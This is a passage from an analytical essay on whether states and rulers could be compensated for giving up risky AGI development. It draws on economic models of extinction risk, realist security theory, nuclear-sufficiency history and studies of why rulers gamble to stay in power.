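How soon this happens depends on γ. With logarithmic utility (γ = 1), the planner runs the AI for 40 years, making everyone 55 times richer and accepting a one-in-three chance of ending humanity. At γ = 2, the planner stops after four and a half years, with people 57% richer and a total risk of 4%. Putting γ = 1.25 into Jones's equations gives about 13 years, almost four times today's consumption and a 13% risk.

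If the risk is 2% a year, the expected loss already exceeds the gain at the start, and the planner never runs the AI, whatever the value of γ. So at least in this model, a modest disagreement about danger can matter more than any disagreement about the value of wealth. The model also implies that people in poor countries should be more willing to gamble than people in rich ones, because they have more to gain from consumption. Jones acknowledges that he made up the 1% and 2% figures.

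In Jones's fuller model, the planner faces a single risk of extinction, at the moment of adopting AI. The table shows the highest risk the planner will accept. Jones reports the figures for γ of 1.01, 2 and 3. The rows for 1.25 and 1.5, which are closer to the measured values, come from putting those numbers into his formula.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
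|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 1.25 | 17% | 40% | 32% | 49% |
| 1.5 | 10% | 34% | 17% | 38% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

For infinite consumption with no change in the death rate, Jones's formula and his other assumptions reduce to

highest acceptable risk = 1 / [γ × (6γ − 5)]

which falls very steeply just above γ = 1. Jones concludes that models with γ of 2 or more are conservative about existential risk, and this is correct. But most of the estimates above are lower than 2. At the value that Freeman and Groom recommend to the Treasury, the planner would accept nearly a one-in-three chance of extinction for infinite consumption. Few people would call that conservative.

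The acceptable risk depends heavily on whether AI also lengthens life, as the columns with a halved death rate show. Jones assumes that AI could cut deaths from 1% of people a year to 0.5%, which would double life expectancy from 100 years to 200. At γ of 2 or 3, this raises the acceptable risk to between a quarter and a third, and whether consumption grows quickly or becomes infinite then makes little difference. The ceiling on the value of consumption doesn't limit the value of extra years of life. The planner also treats death from cancer and death in an AI catastrophe as equally bad, so a lower risk of one can directly offset a higher risk of the other.

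There may therefore be no finite price for giving up AGI. At γ = 2, even infinite consumption would make a year of life only one-sixth more valuable than it is now. Suppose AGI offered a chance of doubling everyone's remaining years, with no risk and no other effect, and ignore discounting. If that chance were greater than one in six, no amount of extra consumption could make up for losing it. At γ = 1.25, the chance would have to be greater than two in three. A higher γ usually lowers the price of restraint by limiting the value of the prize, but here it makes a deal harder because it also limits the value of the payment. Compensation might still work if it paid for another way to lengthen life, such as medical research that doesn't need AGI.

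Caring more about future generations can lower or raise the acceptable risk of catastrophe, depending on whether AI lengthens life. If it does not, the risk worth taking for infinite consumption falls towards zero as the planner's discount rate falls, because the planner puts more value on the future that a catastrophe would destroy. If AI does lengthen life, Jones calculates that more weight on the future raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91% at γ = 2. Part of this increase comes from holding the birth rate constant, so that longer lives also make the population grow faster. In a simpler example, where the number of births each year is fixed and the planner does not discount the future, doubling life expectancy justifies a risk of up to 50%.

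These cutoffs may be too high for anyone who thinks extinction is worse than the sum of the individual deaths. Jones's planner treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Jones acknowledges that many people would disagree and that their cutoffs could be lower.

### The case for gambling on longer life

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) takes the argument from longer life much further. He considers only people alive now, who have about 40 years left on average. He supposes that, with superintelligence, medicine could keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, giving a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching superintelligence immediately would then increase life expectancy unless the chance of it killing everyone were above 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the threshold would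 be 33%.

Bostrom accepts that extra years may have diminishing value. He notes that few people would take a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying at once. He represents this with the formula economists use for wealth, applied to quality-adjusted years of life, and takes a γ of 0.26 from health economics. Because this is far below 1, utility has no ceiling. In the simple comparison between 40 years and 1,400, using this γ reduces the acceptable risk only slightly, from 97% to about 93%.

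The result is quite sensitive to γ. At a γ of 0.5 the acceptable risk would be 83%, and at 0.9 it would be 30%. Someone with a γ of 0.26 would reject the coin flip but accept a 40% chance of immediate death in return for a doubled lifespan. Many people would surely refuse that too. If so, either their returns to extra years diminish faster than Bostrom assumes, or they care about something the formula leaves out, such as the people who depend on them.

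Most of the paper is about when to launch, on the assumption that waiting makes AI safer. Concave utility lengthens the best delay and somewhat lowers the risk at launch. In many of the cases Bostrom considers, the best plan is to reach AGI quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before using it fully, while researchers study the actual system. But a state that accepted lasting restraint would give up what he thinks makes a large risk worth taking.

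Bostrom criticises *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a global ban because they think catastrophe is almost certain. They and Bostrom disagree largely about the odds, since his own simple rule forbids a launch when the risk is above 97%. Others think even a one-in-ten risk to the whole species is intolerable, and they can object that Bostrom leaves out everyone not yet born. He says he does so on purpose, and he cites his earlier work, which found that even very long delays can be best for humanity as a whole if they reduce existential risk.

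Another weakness is the alternative Bostrom compares AGI with. If medicine were going to extend life substantially without AGI, people would lose much less by waiting. Bostrom agrees, and thinks it might make sense to wait 50 years for safer AI if people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years.

He also discusses the view that a life is full at about seventy, after which further years add little. He admits that such saturation in years of life would make the best date for AGI significantly later. He rejects the view on the grounds that people may tire of old age only because of the illness and loneliness that now come with it. In a study he cites of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. This suggests that very old people still want more time, but we can't infer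 from it what the thousandth year would be worth to anyone.

### Beyond the range of the data

The same problem affects the estimates for wealth. Economists estimate γ from income differences within a country, and then use it to value a hundredfold or millionfold gain. Layard and colleagues left out the 5% of people whose incomes were furthest above what their circumstances would predict and the 5% furthest below, partly because happiness showed no clear relationship with income in those groups. Some surveys recorded only income bands, so Layard and colleagues had to assume that people in the top band had an income of one and a half times its lower limit. These are not faults in a study meant for tax policy, but they mean that the ceiling on utility, which makes the price of restraint finite, is extrapolated from a formula, because no survey has reached people near it.

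A small change to the curve outside the range of the data could remove the ceiling. Suppose that γ is 2 until a state is ten times richer than now, and 1 beyond that. No survey of present incomes could distinguish this state from one whose γ is 2 throughout. Yet an even chance of becoming a thousand times richer would be worth 3.1 times its present wealth, an even chance of becoming a million times richer would be worth 35 times, and an even chance of becoming a billion times richer would be worth about 1,100 times. With a constant γ of 2, an even chance of any gain, however large, would never be worth more than twice its present wealth. But if people run out of uses for money, γ rises with wealth and the true price is lower than the formula implies.

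The value of wealth may fall more slowly than the measurements suggest. People in a survey can all buy roughly the same kinds of goods, and the rich have already bought the ones they want most, but new goods appear when a whole economy grows over a long period. By Jones's figures, income per person in the United States has risen about 18-fold since 1870, and much of what Americans now value most, including antibiotics and air travel, was not for sale then at any price. A rich man in 1870 with ten times the money would have bought more houses and horses, and might reasonably have thought he had enough. AGI might bring new goods much faster. One example is the halved death rate in Jones's model, which overturns his cautious result even though γ stays the same.

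New goods also undermine an assumption behind the price. The certainty-equivalent formula treats the wealth a state could win and the wealth others would pay it as the same thing, but if nobody builds AGI, the payment can buy only what exists without it. Suppose a government would value success more than twice as much as an unlimited supply of today's goods, because success would bring things today's economy cannot make. Then no quantity of today's goods could match even a 50% chance of success, although the government's utility is bounded and its returns to ordinary wealth diminish quickly.

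## Whether a state can have enough security

The value of wealth has an upper limit only if a curve that economists fitted to ordinary incomes also holds at far higher ones. The limit on security doesn't depend on that extrapolation, because a country's probability of survival cannot exceed 1. If a country already has a 98% chance of surviving the next few decades intact, AGI can raise that chance by at most two percentage points, however powerful it is.

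Suppose that this government cares only about survival. The AGI gamble brings complete safety with probability p, destruction with probability d, and otherwise no change. If the state's present security is s, the gamble is worth taking only when

d / p < (1 − s) / s

If a government puts its chance of survival at 98% (s = 0.98), a 50% chance of complete safety justifies about a 1% risk of destruction. If it puts its chance of survival at 60%, the justified risk rises to one in three. The curvature γ does not affect these figures, because a government that wants only to survive values every percentage point of survival probability equally.

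So how much a government gives up by showing restraint depends on how safe it thinks it is now and how much its safety would improve with more power. That improvement is hard to judge because other states react to a neighbour's power.

### How much power makes a state safe

Realists explain what states do mainly by the need to survive in a world with no government above them. They disagree about how much power is enough, a dispute Fiammenghi (2011) lays out in *The Security Curve and the Structure of International Politics*. Defensive realists think a state can have enough. Kenneth Waltz argued that weakness may invite an attack, but that too much strength may lead other states to arm and combine against the strong one. Charles Glaser added that a build-up can even leave a state weaker relative to its rivals, because they rearm in response. Offensive realists such as John Mearsheimer think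 a state can guarantee its security only by gathering as much power as possible. They argue that security dilemmas would hardly ever arise if states could safely stop at some adequate level.

The security dilemma is that much of what a state does to protect itself makes others less safe. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis 1978), the standard account, gives the example of the British navy before the First World War. Britain needed a large fleet to keep its shipping lanes open, but the same fleet could seize German trade and colonies. The dilemma is worse for some states than for others. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain was protected by the sea and could wait until an aggressor had shown its intentions. Austria had strong neighbours on every side and could not wait, so it claimed a right to interfere in their politics.

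Jervis also thinks that governments facing the same danger differ in how much they will give up for a little more security, so two equally safe states might demand quite different compensation for restraint. He distinguishes being safe because you are hard to attack from being safe because you are stronger than everybody else. The second kind of safety lets a state exploit others, so they arm against it. Any security offered to a state in return for restraint should therefore make it harder to attack, rather than stronger than everybody else, or the next state that has to agree will be less secure.

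Randall Schweller disputes that all states seek security. He sees it as the goal of status-quo states, which want to keep what they have, and says realists have neglected the states that want to change the existing order. If a state wants more than safety, a ceiling on security does not limit what it would demand to give up an AGI gamble. Fiammenghi answers that expansion does not prove a state wants more than security. A firm can raise its profits by growing, standing still or shrinking, depending on the market, and a state can likewise seek security by expanding, holding on or retreating. This is fair, but it also means that an outsider who watches a state expand cannot tell whether it would ever have enough.

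Robert Gilpin's rule for when states stop expanding does not depend on their motives. In *Growth and Expansion*, a chapter of *War and Change in World Politics*, Gilpin (1981) assumes that a state expands until the marginal cost of further change at least equals the marginal benefit. Growth at first makes further growth easier, since a larger state has more resources and economies of scale. If that continued, one state would eventually rule everything. Gilpin thinks this has not happened because at some point expansion costs more and brings in less. In another chapter, *Stability and Change*, he says that states weigh costs and benefits this way whether their interests are security, profit or welfare.

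Gilpin's rule does not show that states are saturated. A state that stops expanding because the next province costs too much may still want it, and would start again if expansion became cheaper. Enthusiasts for AGI expect it to make both wealth and military power much cheaper to acquire. That states have stopped expanding at today's costs is therefore weak evidence that they would turn down what AGI could give them.

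### The security curve

Fiammenghi thinks defensive and offensive realists are each right about states at different levels of power. He measures a state's power as its share of the system's total capabilities, and traces how its chance of survival changes as that share grows from almost nothing.

Any increase in strength makes a weak state more secure. It becomes a more useful ally, and its enemies find it harder to organise against it than to live with it. The gains shrink once its alliance is strong enough to deter an attack, because its allies then need its extra strength less and have more reason to fear its control over them, so some of them leave. Neutral states see that they may soon have nobody left to join, and take sides against it. Eventually more strength no longer makes up for the lost friends and new enemies. Fiammenghi calls the point where the state's security peaks the security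 threshold.

Past the point of greatest security, a state becomes less safe as it grows stronger. France was most secure in 1739–40, when it was not overwhelmingly strong. In 1807, under Napoleon, it was the strongest power in Europe but increasingly at risk. Germany was stronger but less secure in 1908 than in 1887, when Bismarck's treaties protected it.

The decline in security ends when the state is so strong that no coalition could beat it. Other states then comply because resistance is pointless, and the state's security rises again. Fiammenghi's examples are Macedonia and Rome against the Greek city-states, and the United States after the Soviet collapse.

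He puts the peak for Europe's land powers at about a third of the system's military capabilities, the share at which Jack Levy and William Thompson found that other great powers tended to combine against the leader. He puts the point of dominance at about 45% rather than the logical 50%, because opponents who must act through an alliance cannot use everything they have. He admits the one-third figure may look rather arbitrary, and he expects the peak to come later when there are only two great powers.

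The effect on a state's willingness to gamble is easiest to see with invented numbers that follow the shape of the curve.

| Share of military capabilities | Security |
|---|---|
| 20% | 0.80 |
| 30% | 0.93 |
| 33% | 0.95 |
| 40% | 0.85 |
| 50% | 0.99 |

Suppose the AGI gamble ends either in dominance, with half of all capabilities, or in a setback to a fifth. A state at the peak, with 33%, should accept only if its chance of dominance is above 79%, while a stronger state, with 40%, should accept if its chance is above 26%. The stronger state would even accept a 50-50 bet between rising to 50% and falling to 30%, which keeps its average share at 40% but raises its average security from 0.85 to 0.96.

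So security has an upper limit, but it is not concave in power. If it were, the state would refuse that bet. More power makes a state safer up to a peak, then less safe, then safer again on the last stretch of the curve, where a decisive strategic advantage lies. A government past the peak may rationally gamble to gain that advantage, even if it only wants to survive.

The ceiling on security still limits how much the state would need to be offered to give up the gamble. If the state with 40% gambles at even odds of dominance or a setback to a fifth, its average security is 0.895, so an offer that raised its present security by 4.5 percentage points would match the gamble. It might not need an outside offer, because falling back to 33% would give it a security of 0.95, which beats the gamble unless dominance is very likely. Fiammenghi mentions retreat as a sensible choice for a state that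 has passed the peak and lacks the means or ambition to dominate. But retreat works only if other states believe it is real, and a government that stops a secret AGI programme may find it hard to show that it has stopped.

The curve has weaknesses that matter for AGI. Fiammenghi assumes that states resist a strong rival mainly by forming alliances and that arming at home does little, but the obvious response to a state pursuing AGI is to build AGI at home. He also sets aside Levy and Thompson's later finding that other states seldom ally against a leading sea power. Nobody knows whether they would treat a leader in AI more like a land power such as Napoleonic France or a sea power such as Victorian Britain. In 2011 he judged that the United States was already past the point of dominance and that China and Russia could not challenge it. China's nuclear build-up since then suggests that the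 United States had not reached that point, or that a state can reach it and later lose it.

### How many warheads are enough

Nuclear weapons allow a more precise test, because officials once calculated how many a state needs. Leitenberg (2026) explains that this calculation is possible because large cities and infrastructure cannot move, so planners can count the targets and match weapons to them if the enemy has no active defences.

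Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary, gave President Johnson such a calculation on 3 December 1964 in a top-secret memorandum, *Recommended FY 1966-1970 Programs for Strategic Offensive Forces* (McNamara, 1964), which the National Security Archive has since published. The table shows his estimates of the damage one-megaton warheads would do to the Soviet Union if the attacker aimed to kill as many people as possible and the Soviets had only their existing fallout shelters. The last two columns, calculated from his figures, show what each extra hundred warheads adds.

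| Warheads delivered | Deaths (millions) | Share of population | Share of industry destroyed | Extra deaths per 100 warheads (millions) | Extra industry per 100 warheads (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 25 | 11% | 50% | 25 | 50 |
| 200 | 46 | 19% | 65% | 21 | 15 |
| 400 | 68 | 28% | 74% | 11 | 4.5 |
| 800 | 94 | 39% | 77% | 6.5 | 0.75 |
| 1,200 | 109 | 45% | 79% | 3.75 | 0.5 |
| 1,600 | 118 | 49% | 80% | 2.25 | 0.25 |

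Each additional warhead destroys less because the remaining targets are smaller. The hundred largest Soviet cities held 24% of the population and 64% of industrial capacity, while the next hundred added only 6 percentage points of population and 9 of industrial capacity. McNamara saw rapidly diminishing returns after about 400 warheads, and noted that beyond about 850, each one would be used on a town of fewer than 20,000 people.

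The ability to destroy Soviet cities makes Americans safer by deterring an attack, so someone has to judge how much destruction would deter a Soviet leader. In the opening pages of the US Department of Defense memorandum, McNamara conceded that nobody could say precisely. He thought it reasonable to assume that any industrialised nation would find it intolerable to lose about a quarter of its population and more than two-thirds of its industry. According to his table, that much destruction would take somewhere between 200 and 400 delivered warheads.

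McNamara's standard later fell to killing 20–25% of the population and destroying half of industry, according to the *Editorial Note* from the US State Department's Office of the Historian. The *Editorial Note* also gives newer estimates that 200 warheads would kill 21% of the population and destroy 72% of industry. Two of McNamara's former officials, Alain Enthoven and Wayne Smith, described the standard as a judgement that the secretary reached and the president and Congress accepted. "Enough" was therefore partly a convention, but the diminishing returns from extra warheads do not depend on where McNamara set the standard.

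These figures are for warheads delivered. A state must own more than it expects to deliver, because some will fail and an enemy may destroy others first. McNamara allowed for this when he calculated that, even after a Soviet first strike, the missiles he already had authority to build could kill 105 million people and destroy 78% of Soviet industry. About 600 more weapons carried by bombers would kill another 10 to 15 million people and destroy another percentage point or two of industry.

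### Why the build-up went on

By this measure the United States had enough in 1964, and in some respects it stopped building up. McNamara held the Minuteman force, the main land-based missile, at 1,000. In the US Department of Defense's *Recommended FY 1967-71 Strategic Offensive and Defensive Forces* (1965), he recommended $27.3 billion for strategic forces for 1967 to 1971, while the armed services wanted $50.5 billion.

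But the number of warheads kept rising. In a 1967 speech, *Mutual Deterrence*, McNamara said that 400 delivered weapons could destroy over a third of the Soviet population and half of its industry, while American alert forces alone carried more than 2,200. Engineers then learned to put several warheads on one missile and aim each at a different target. During the SALT II arms treaty negotiations in the 1970s, Friel put American missiles and bombers at over 10,000 deliverable warheads, 25 times McNamara's 400, and the Soviet force at over 5,000. The Soviet Union had started far behind, with 224 intercontinental missile launchers in 1965 against 854 American ones. By October 1972 it had 1,527, according to the CIA's *Soviet Forces for Intercontinental Attack*.

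One reason is that destroying cities was never the only aim. In his 1961 *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Kennedy*, McNamara rejected "minimum deterrence", a force able to destroy Soviet cities but not Soviet weapons, partly because war might begin by accident and he wanted some ability to limit the damage if it did. Limiting damage calls for counterforce, which means attacking the enemy's nuclear forces, and the number of targets grows whenever the enemy builds more weapons. Missile defence and shelters can also limit damage, but they too encourage the enemy to build more weapons.

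McNamara's 1965 figures show how much the Soviet response could matter. Without new American defences, a Soviet first strike in 1975 would kill 130 to 135 million Americans. Spending $35.7 billion over ten years on limiting damage would reduce this to between 50 and 80 million. If the Soviets responded with many more missiles and defences of their own, a similar programme would leave 75 to 100 million dead. The United States would also have to spend $28.5 billion instead of $16.8 billion to keep its ability to destroy Soviet society. In his 1966 *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*, he observed that each side seemed to see the other's forces as a potential first-strike threat. Limiting damage, unlike destroying cities, has no natural stopping point, and it sets off the reaction that Waltz and Glaser describe.

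Hedging also increased the demand for weapons. McNamara recommended the multiple-warhead Poseidon missile in 1966 partly in case the Soviets built a very large missile defence, although he thought this unlikely. A planner who insists on 400 delivered warheads needs 500 if four-fifths will get through, but 4,000 if only a tenth will. A government that wants only a fixed amount of deterrence can therefore keep wanting more weapons if it keeps imagining worse threats to them.

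Some officials also thought that superiority had political uses. Boylan, Brennan and Kahn (1972) collected the arguments for the Pentagon in *An Analysis of "Assured Destruction"*. They quote McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, who wrote in 1964 that presidents knew missiles had diminishing returns but refused to define enough in absolute terms, and instead measured American strength against Soviet strength and aimed to stay ahead. By 1969 Bundy wrote that even ten bombs on ten cities would be "a disaster beyond history".

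Boylan and colleagues themselves thought an absolute standard was dangerous. If one side had many more weapons, its leader could claim in a crisis that he preferred war to backing down, and the other side might give way even if he was bluffing. They also saw little evidence that Soviet leaders shared the American idea of enough. Anastas Mikoyan, a senior Soviet leader, reportedly told allied ambassadors that Moscow had put missiles in Cuba partly to change the balance of power. RAND's *Objectives of the United States Military Posture* had already made a related argument against minimum deterrence, that in some crises Soviet leaders might believe not striking would be far worse for them than the ten million deaths that advocates of small forces had in mind.

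This argument for superiority treats nuclear weapons as a positional good, whose value lies in having more than the other side. For a government that thinks this way, no number of weapons is enough. As with any purely relative aim, though, both sides could stop adding weapons together and lose nothing.

Domestic politics also set the size of arsenals. Arms Control Wonk (2011), a blog on arms control, quotes Bundy's later admission that McNamara chose 1,000 Minuteman missiles because Congress would find it "acceptably large". McNamara could not show that strategy required so many, but the air force wanted between 2,400 and 10,000. Kermit Gordon, Johnson's budget director, had told the president in the *Memorandum from Gordon to President Johnson, December 9* that 950 would virtually meet the goal of assured destruction even on pessimistic assumptions. Gordon still recommended 1,200 by 1969,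 but on a slower schedule. A state may thus keep buying something long after it stops being useful to the state, because the purchase benefits a military service, a contractor or a politician. Anyone negotiating over AGI would probably face similar interests.

Each of these explanations has some support, but the record does not show how much each contributed. Together they make it unsafe to infer from the build-up that more warheads were making either country safer, or to assume that governments stop adding weapons once more would not make their countries safer.

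### Small arsenals and a growing one

Britain and France have lived for decades with far fewer nuclear weapons than Russia. Britain set its ceiling at 225 warheads and raised it to 260 in 2021, according to Kristensen and Korda (2026) in *World nuclear forces*. The News' *Nuclear disarmament era in reverse* describes both countries' arsenals as smaller but stable. Neither has tried to match Russia's stockpile, which Kristensen and Korda put at about 4,400. This is the best evidence that a nuclear state can decide it has enough. It is imperfect because both countries are allied with the United States, which has thousands of warheads, and they might want more of their own if they had to face Russia alone.

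China had no such ally for most of its nuclear history, and for decades it kept at most a few hundred warheads, normally stored apart from its missiles. It is now expanding its arsenal quickly. Kristensen and Korda estimate that it had about 620 warheads in January 2026, up from 600 a year earlier, and more launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles than either Russia or the United States. The US Defense Department thinks China has loaded more than 100 missiles into three new silo fields. Perhaps 34 of its warheads are with deployed forces.

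This has at least two possible explanations. China may have always wanted more than minimal deterrence and only recently been able to afford it. Or it may want the same deterrence as before but doubt that a small force would survive an American attack. Kristensen and Korda lean towards the second explanation for the warheads now on deployed missiles, which appear to be meant to strengthen China's ability to strike back. If they are right, China's idea of enough security has changed little, but reaching it now takes more weapons. An offer that protected China's ability to retaliate could then be worth more to it than money. But if China wants parity or more, such an offer would achieve little.

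SIPRI (2026), the Stockholm peace research institute, counts about 12,187 nuclear warheads worldwide, of which 9,745 are in military stockpiles for potential use. These stockpiles grew by roughly 130 warheads during 2025, and Kristensen and Korda report that all nine nuclear states strengthened their arsenals. The worldwide total still fell because Russia and the United States, which hold about 83% of the usable warheads, are dismantling old ones. The American stockpile of around 3,700 is much smaller than the country's strategic force alone was in the 1970s. The United States could hardly have given up so many warheads if each had been adding much to its security, which supports McNamara's view of where the gains flatten.

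### Whether AGI would change what counts as enough

On McNamara's figures, deterrence levels off after a few hundred delivered warheads, so a state with a secure force of that size should gain little from more power of the same kind. But he also described a force beyond that plateau, a "full first strike capability" that could destroy so much of the Soviet arsenal that the rest could not severely damage the United States. This is the nuclear version of dominance on Fiammenghi's curve. McNamara rejected it as a goal in 1961. Five years later he also rejected a plan to keep American deaths very low against any Soviet attack, which he thought probably infeasible because the Soviets could respond.

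AGI might make a disarming first strike feasible, for instance by helping the attacker find hidden submarines and mobile missiles or shoot down any missiles that survived. It might equally help the defender hide them. A government that believes AGI could enable such a strike has a reason to pursue it, even if another thousand warheads would be useless. It also has a reason to fear a rival's AGI, which could make its currently sufficient arsenal inadequate.

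The more dangerous a nuclear state thinks the present balance is, the more it expects to gain from disarming everyone else. Suppose that dominance would remove all risk of destruction by war, and that the government looks 30 years ahead. If it puts today's risk at 0.1% a year, its security, meaning its chance of avoiding destruction over those 30 years, is about 97%, and an even chance of dominance justifies a risk of destruction of only 1.5%. If it puts today's risk at 1% a year, its security is about 74%, and the same chance of dominance justifies a risk of almost 18%. A government that trusts deterrence should therefore want little in return for giving up the AGI gamble, as long as its rivals give it up too. A government that expects deterrence to fail eventually will want much more in return, and will want it in the form of greater safety.

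## Rulers who want to stay in power

Leaders can lose power through coups, elections and quarrels inside a ruling party even when their countries face no danger from abroad, and these leaders would be the ones deciding whether to pursue AGI. *The Political Economics of Non-democracy* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) surveys research on autocracies and explains much of what dictators do, from censoring newspapers to appointing incompetent loyalists, as attempts to keep their regimes in power.

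Regime survival has the same ceiling as security. Suppose that success with AGI would guarantee a ruler's hold on power and failure would end it. A ruler who cares only about staying in power then gains from the gamble only if its chance of success is higher than their present chance of survival. That threshold is 90% for a ruler who is 90% secure and 30% for one who is 30% secure. If the gamble has a 50% chance of success, the more secure ruler would refrain without compensation, while the less secure one would want an offer that raised their chance of survival by 20 percentage points.

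A ruler may be attracted to a gamble that is terrible for the country. If the country has a 95% chance of surviving and its ruler has a 30% chance, a gamble with a 40% chance of making both safe and a 60% chance of ruining both raises the ruler's chance by 10 percentage points and lowers the country's by 55.

This example assumes that a ruler whose gamble failed would lose power, but rulers sometimes survive failure. Saddam Hussein lost the Gulf War in 1991 and ruled Iraq for another 12 years. If a ruler who is 90% secure would still have an 80% chance of surviving a failed gamble, a 50% chance of success is good enough. A small concession is therefore enough to restrain a secure ruler only if failure would endanger the ruler personally. Failure would do so if it meant an AI disaster that killed everyone, but it might not if the programme only wasted money.

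### Gambling for resurrection

The best-known account of why threatened leaders take risks is *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection* (Downs and Rocke 1994), which is about war. Citizens know much less than their leader about a foreign conflict, so they can't tell whether a decision was wise when the leader made it, and they judge by the result. Removing leaders who lose wars discourages reckless ones, but it also punishes some who chose well and were unlucky. And when a war is going badly, a leader who would lose power if it stopped now has a reason to continue it, even if a well-informed public would want to stop. Downs and Rocke call this gambling for resurrection.

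Leaders may gamble even when the public knows everything. In the model of Goemans and Fey (2008), in *Risky but Rational*, a leader values office at 1 and losing it at 0, and needs the backing of at least half of a group of supporters. A dispute with another country can end anywhere from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), and the better it ends, the likelier each supporter is to back the leader. With 200 supporters, their formula gives these chances of staying in office:

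| How the dispute ends | Chance of keeping office |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | almost 0 |
| 0.4 | 8% |
| 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.6 | 92% |
| 0.8 | almost 100% |

A leader who expects an outcome of 0.4 has an 8% chance of staying in power. A coin flip between 0.2 and 0.6 has the same average result for the country but raises that chance to 46%. For a leader who expects 0.6, a coin flip between 0.4 and 0.8 lowers the chance from 92% to 54%. The same person would therefore take risks in the first position and avoid them in the second. Prospect theory, a psychological account of choice, also predicts that people who face losses will take risks, but Goemans and Fey get this result without relying on psychology.

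An opponent can sometimes prevent the gamble by offering better terms, though it may prefer not to. Goemans and Fey's main case is Germany's decision of 9 January 1917 to let its submarines sink ships without restriction, which German leaders knew would probably bring the United States into the war. These leaders expected to lose a long war. They also refused to reward the working class with political reform, which left only the spoils of victory, so they feared that a peace without gains would mean higher taxes and the end of the monarchy. British leaders could offer reform, and in 1918 they more than doubled the electorate.

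The British government knew that Germany's submarines were a threat, but in December 1916 the prime minister, David Lloyd George, demanded terms that British leaders knew Germany would refuse. He was confident of winning the war and staying in office, so he preferred letting Germany gamble to offering it terms it would accept. A government that could offer a rival enough to give up an AGI gamble might also let the rival go ahead if it thought the gamble would probably fail.

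This is a single case, which Goemans and Fey chose to illustrate the mechanism because their model is hard to test statistically. Germany's naval staff had also promised that the submarines would force Britain to make peace within five months, so bad advice about the odds may explain the decision just as well as fear of revolution does.

### What happens to fallen rulers

How hard a ruler will fight to stay in office also depends on what is likely to happen to them after they lose it. In *Fighting for Survival*, Goemans (2000) compares democracies, dictatorships and the mixed regimes between them. He finds that only the leaders of mixed regimes are likely to lose power and also be exiled, imprisoned or killed whether they lose a war moderately or disastrously. Since a moderate defeat is as bad for them as a disastrous one, they have little to lose by fighting on. In *War and Punishment*,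 Goemans argues that democracies prefer to get out of losing wars quickly.

Suppose that staying in power is worth 1 to a ruler, a comfortable retirement 0.6, and prison or death 0. Without the AGI gamble, the ruler has a 30% chance of staying in office. If losing power always means prison, the gamble is justified when its chance of success is above 30%, as before. But if an ordinary fall means retirement and only a failed gamble means prison, not gambling is worth 0.72 (0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.6), so the ruler will gamble only if the chance of success is above 72%. A safe retirement can make an insecure ruler almost as cautious as a secure one.

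In *Regime Type, the Fate of Leaders, and War*, Debs and Goemans (2010) reach a similar conclusion about bargaining. In their model, leaders concede more when the outcome has less effect on how long they stay in office and when losing office is less dangerous. They report that the model correctly predicts which kinds of non-democratic regime get involved in wars.

No one can easily promise a dictator a safe retirement, because the next ruler decides whether to keep the promise. In Egorov and Sonin's model, rulers who spare defeated rivals can expect mercy in turn, while those who have killed a predecessor are more likely to be killed themselves. Foreign governments could offer exile, but a dictator would remember that rebels killed Muammar Gaddafi less than eight years after he gave up Libya's weapons programmes.

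Institutions can make leaving office safer. Egorov and Sonin credit Mexico's former ruling party, and the Chinese Communist Party after Mao's death, with replacing their leaders regularly, and note that China has since removed the limits on its paramount leader's power. If this has made leaving office more dangerous for a Chinese leader, restraint may have become harder for China to accept, even without any change in the country's security.

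Outsiders can only guess how secure such a leader feels, and the leader may not know how secure their position is, because people who fear the police applaud regardless of what they think. Egorov and Sonin add that dictators tend to surround themselves with loyal but incompetent subordinates, because competent ones are more likely to betray them. A ruler in this position could badly misjudge the chance of a coup and the chance that an AGI gamble would succeed.

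### Elected leaders

Most elected leaders can retire safely, which should make them cautious. They also face voters every few years, so a gamble helps them stay in office only if it succeeds in time. An AGI programme that needs six years cannot help a president win an election in two, unless the promise of AGI wins votes before anyone has built it. Much of the danger would also come after the election.

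How much compensation an elected leader would need to give up an AGI gamble therefore depends heavily on how voters would react now. If voters fear AGI, a leader might gain votes by giving it up and need no compensation. But voters who judge by results, as in Downs and Rocke's account, may punish restraint even when it was wise, because they can see a rival country pulling ahead but not a catastrophe that restraint prevented.

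An American president in a second term has no further election to win, and is left with concern for the country, the party and a place in history. Calculations about staying in power therefore do little to predict what such a president would do.

### Rulers who fear change

Insecure rulers do not always want new technology. In *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2006) argue that innovation often erodes the advantages of being in power, so an elite may block it even when it would make the country richer. They call this the political replacement effect. For example, a ruler who has a 70% chance of staying in power and expects industrialisation to lower it to 50% will oppose industrialising unless the extra wealth makes up for the added risk.

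In their model, elites have little reason to block change if they face strong political competition, since they may lose power anyway, or if they are so entrenched that change cannot remove them. Elites between these extremes block change because they have a good chance of surviving without it and a worse chance with it. This fits with gambling for resurrection. A ruler who will probably survive without AGI has a reason to fear the upheaval it would bring, whereas a ruler who will probably fall may welcome it. Elites are also less likely to block change when there is a threat from abroad.

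Acemoglu and Robinson use the theory to explain why Russia and Austria-Hungary industrialised later than Britain, Germany and the United States. Railways are a favourite example, and some evidence supports it. *Named for Imperial Highnesses*, a short history of the Habsburg railways, reports that Emperor Francis I rejected the banker Salomon Rothschild's first application to build a line because he saw it as a danger to absolutism.

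But in 1824 Francis himself granted the right to build a horse-drawn railway from the Danube to Budweis, according to History of Railroad's *Second Railway in Continental Europe*. His successor, Ferdinand I, approved Rothschild's line, which reached Brno in 1839. By 1846 Austria had 1,367 kilometres of track, compared with 1,459 in France and 3,773 in England, according to *Into an Uncertain Future* (2009). The empire was larger than France, so its network was thinner, but its government does not seem to have been determined to keep railways out.

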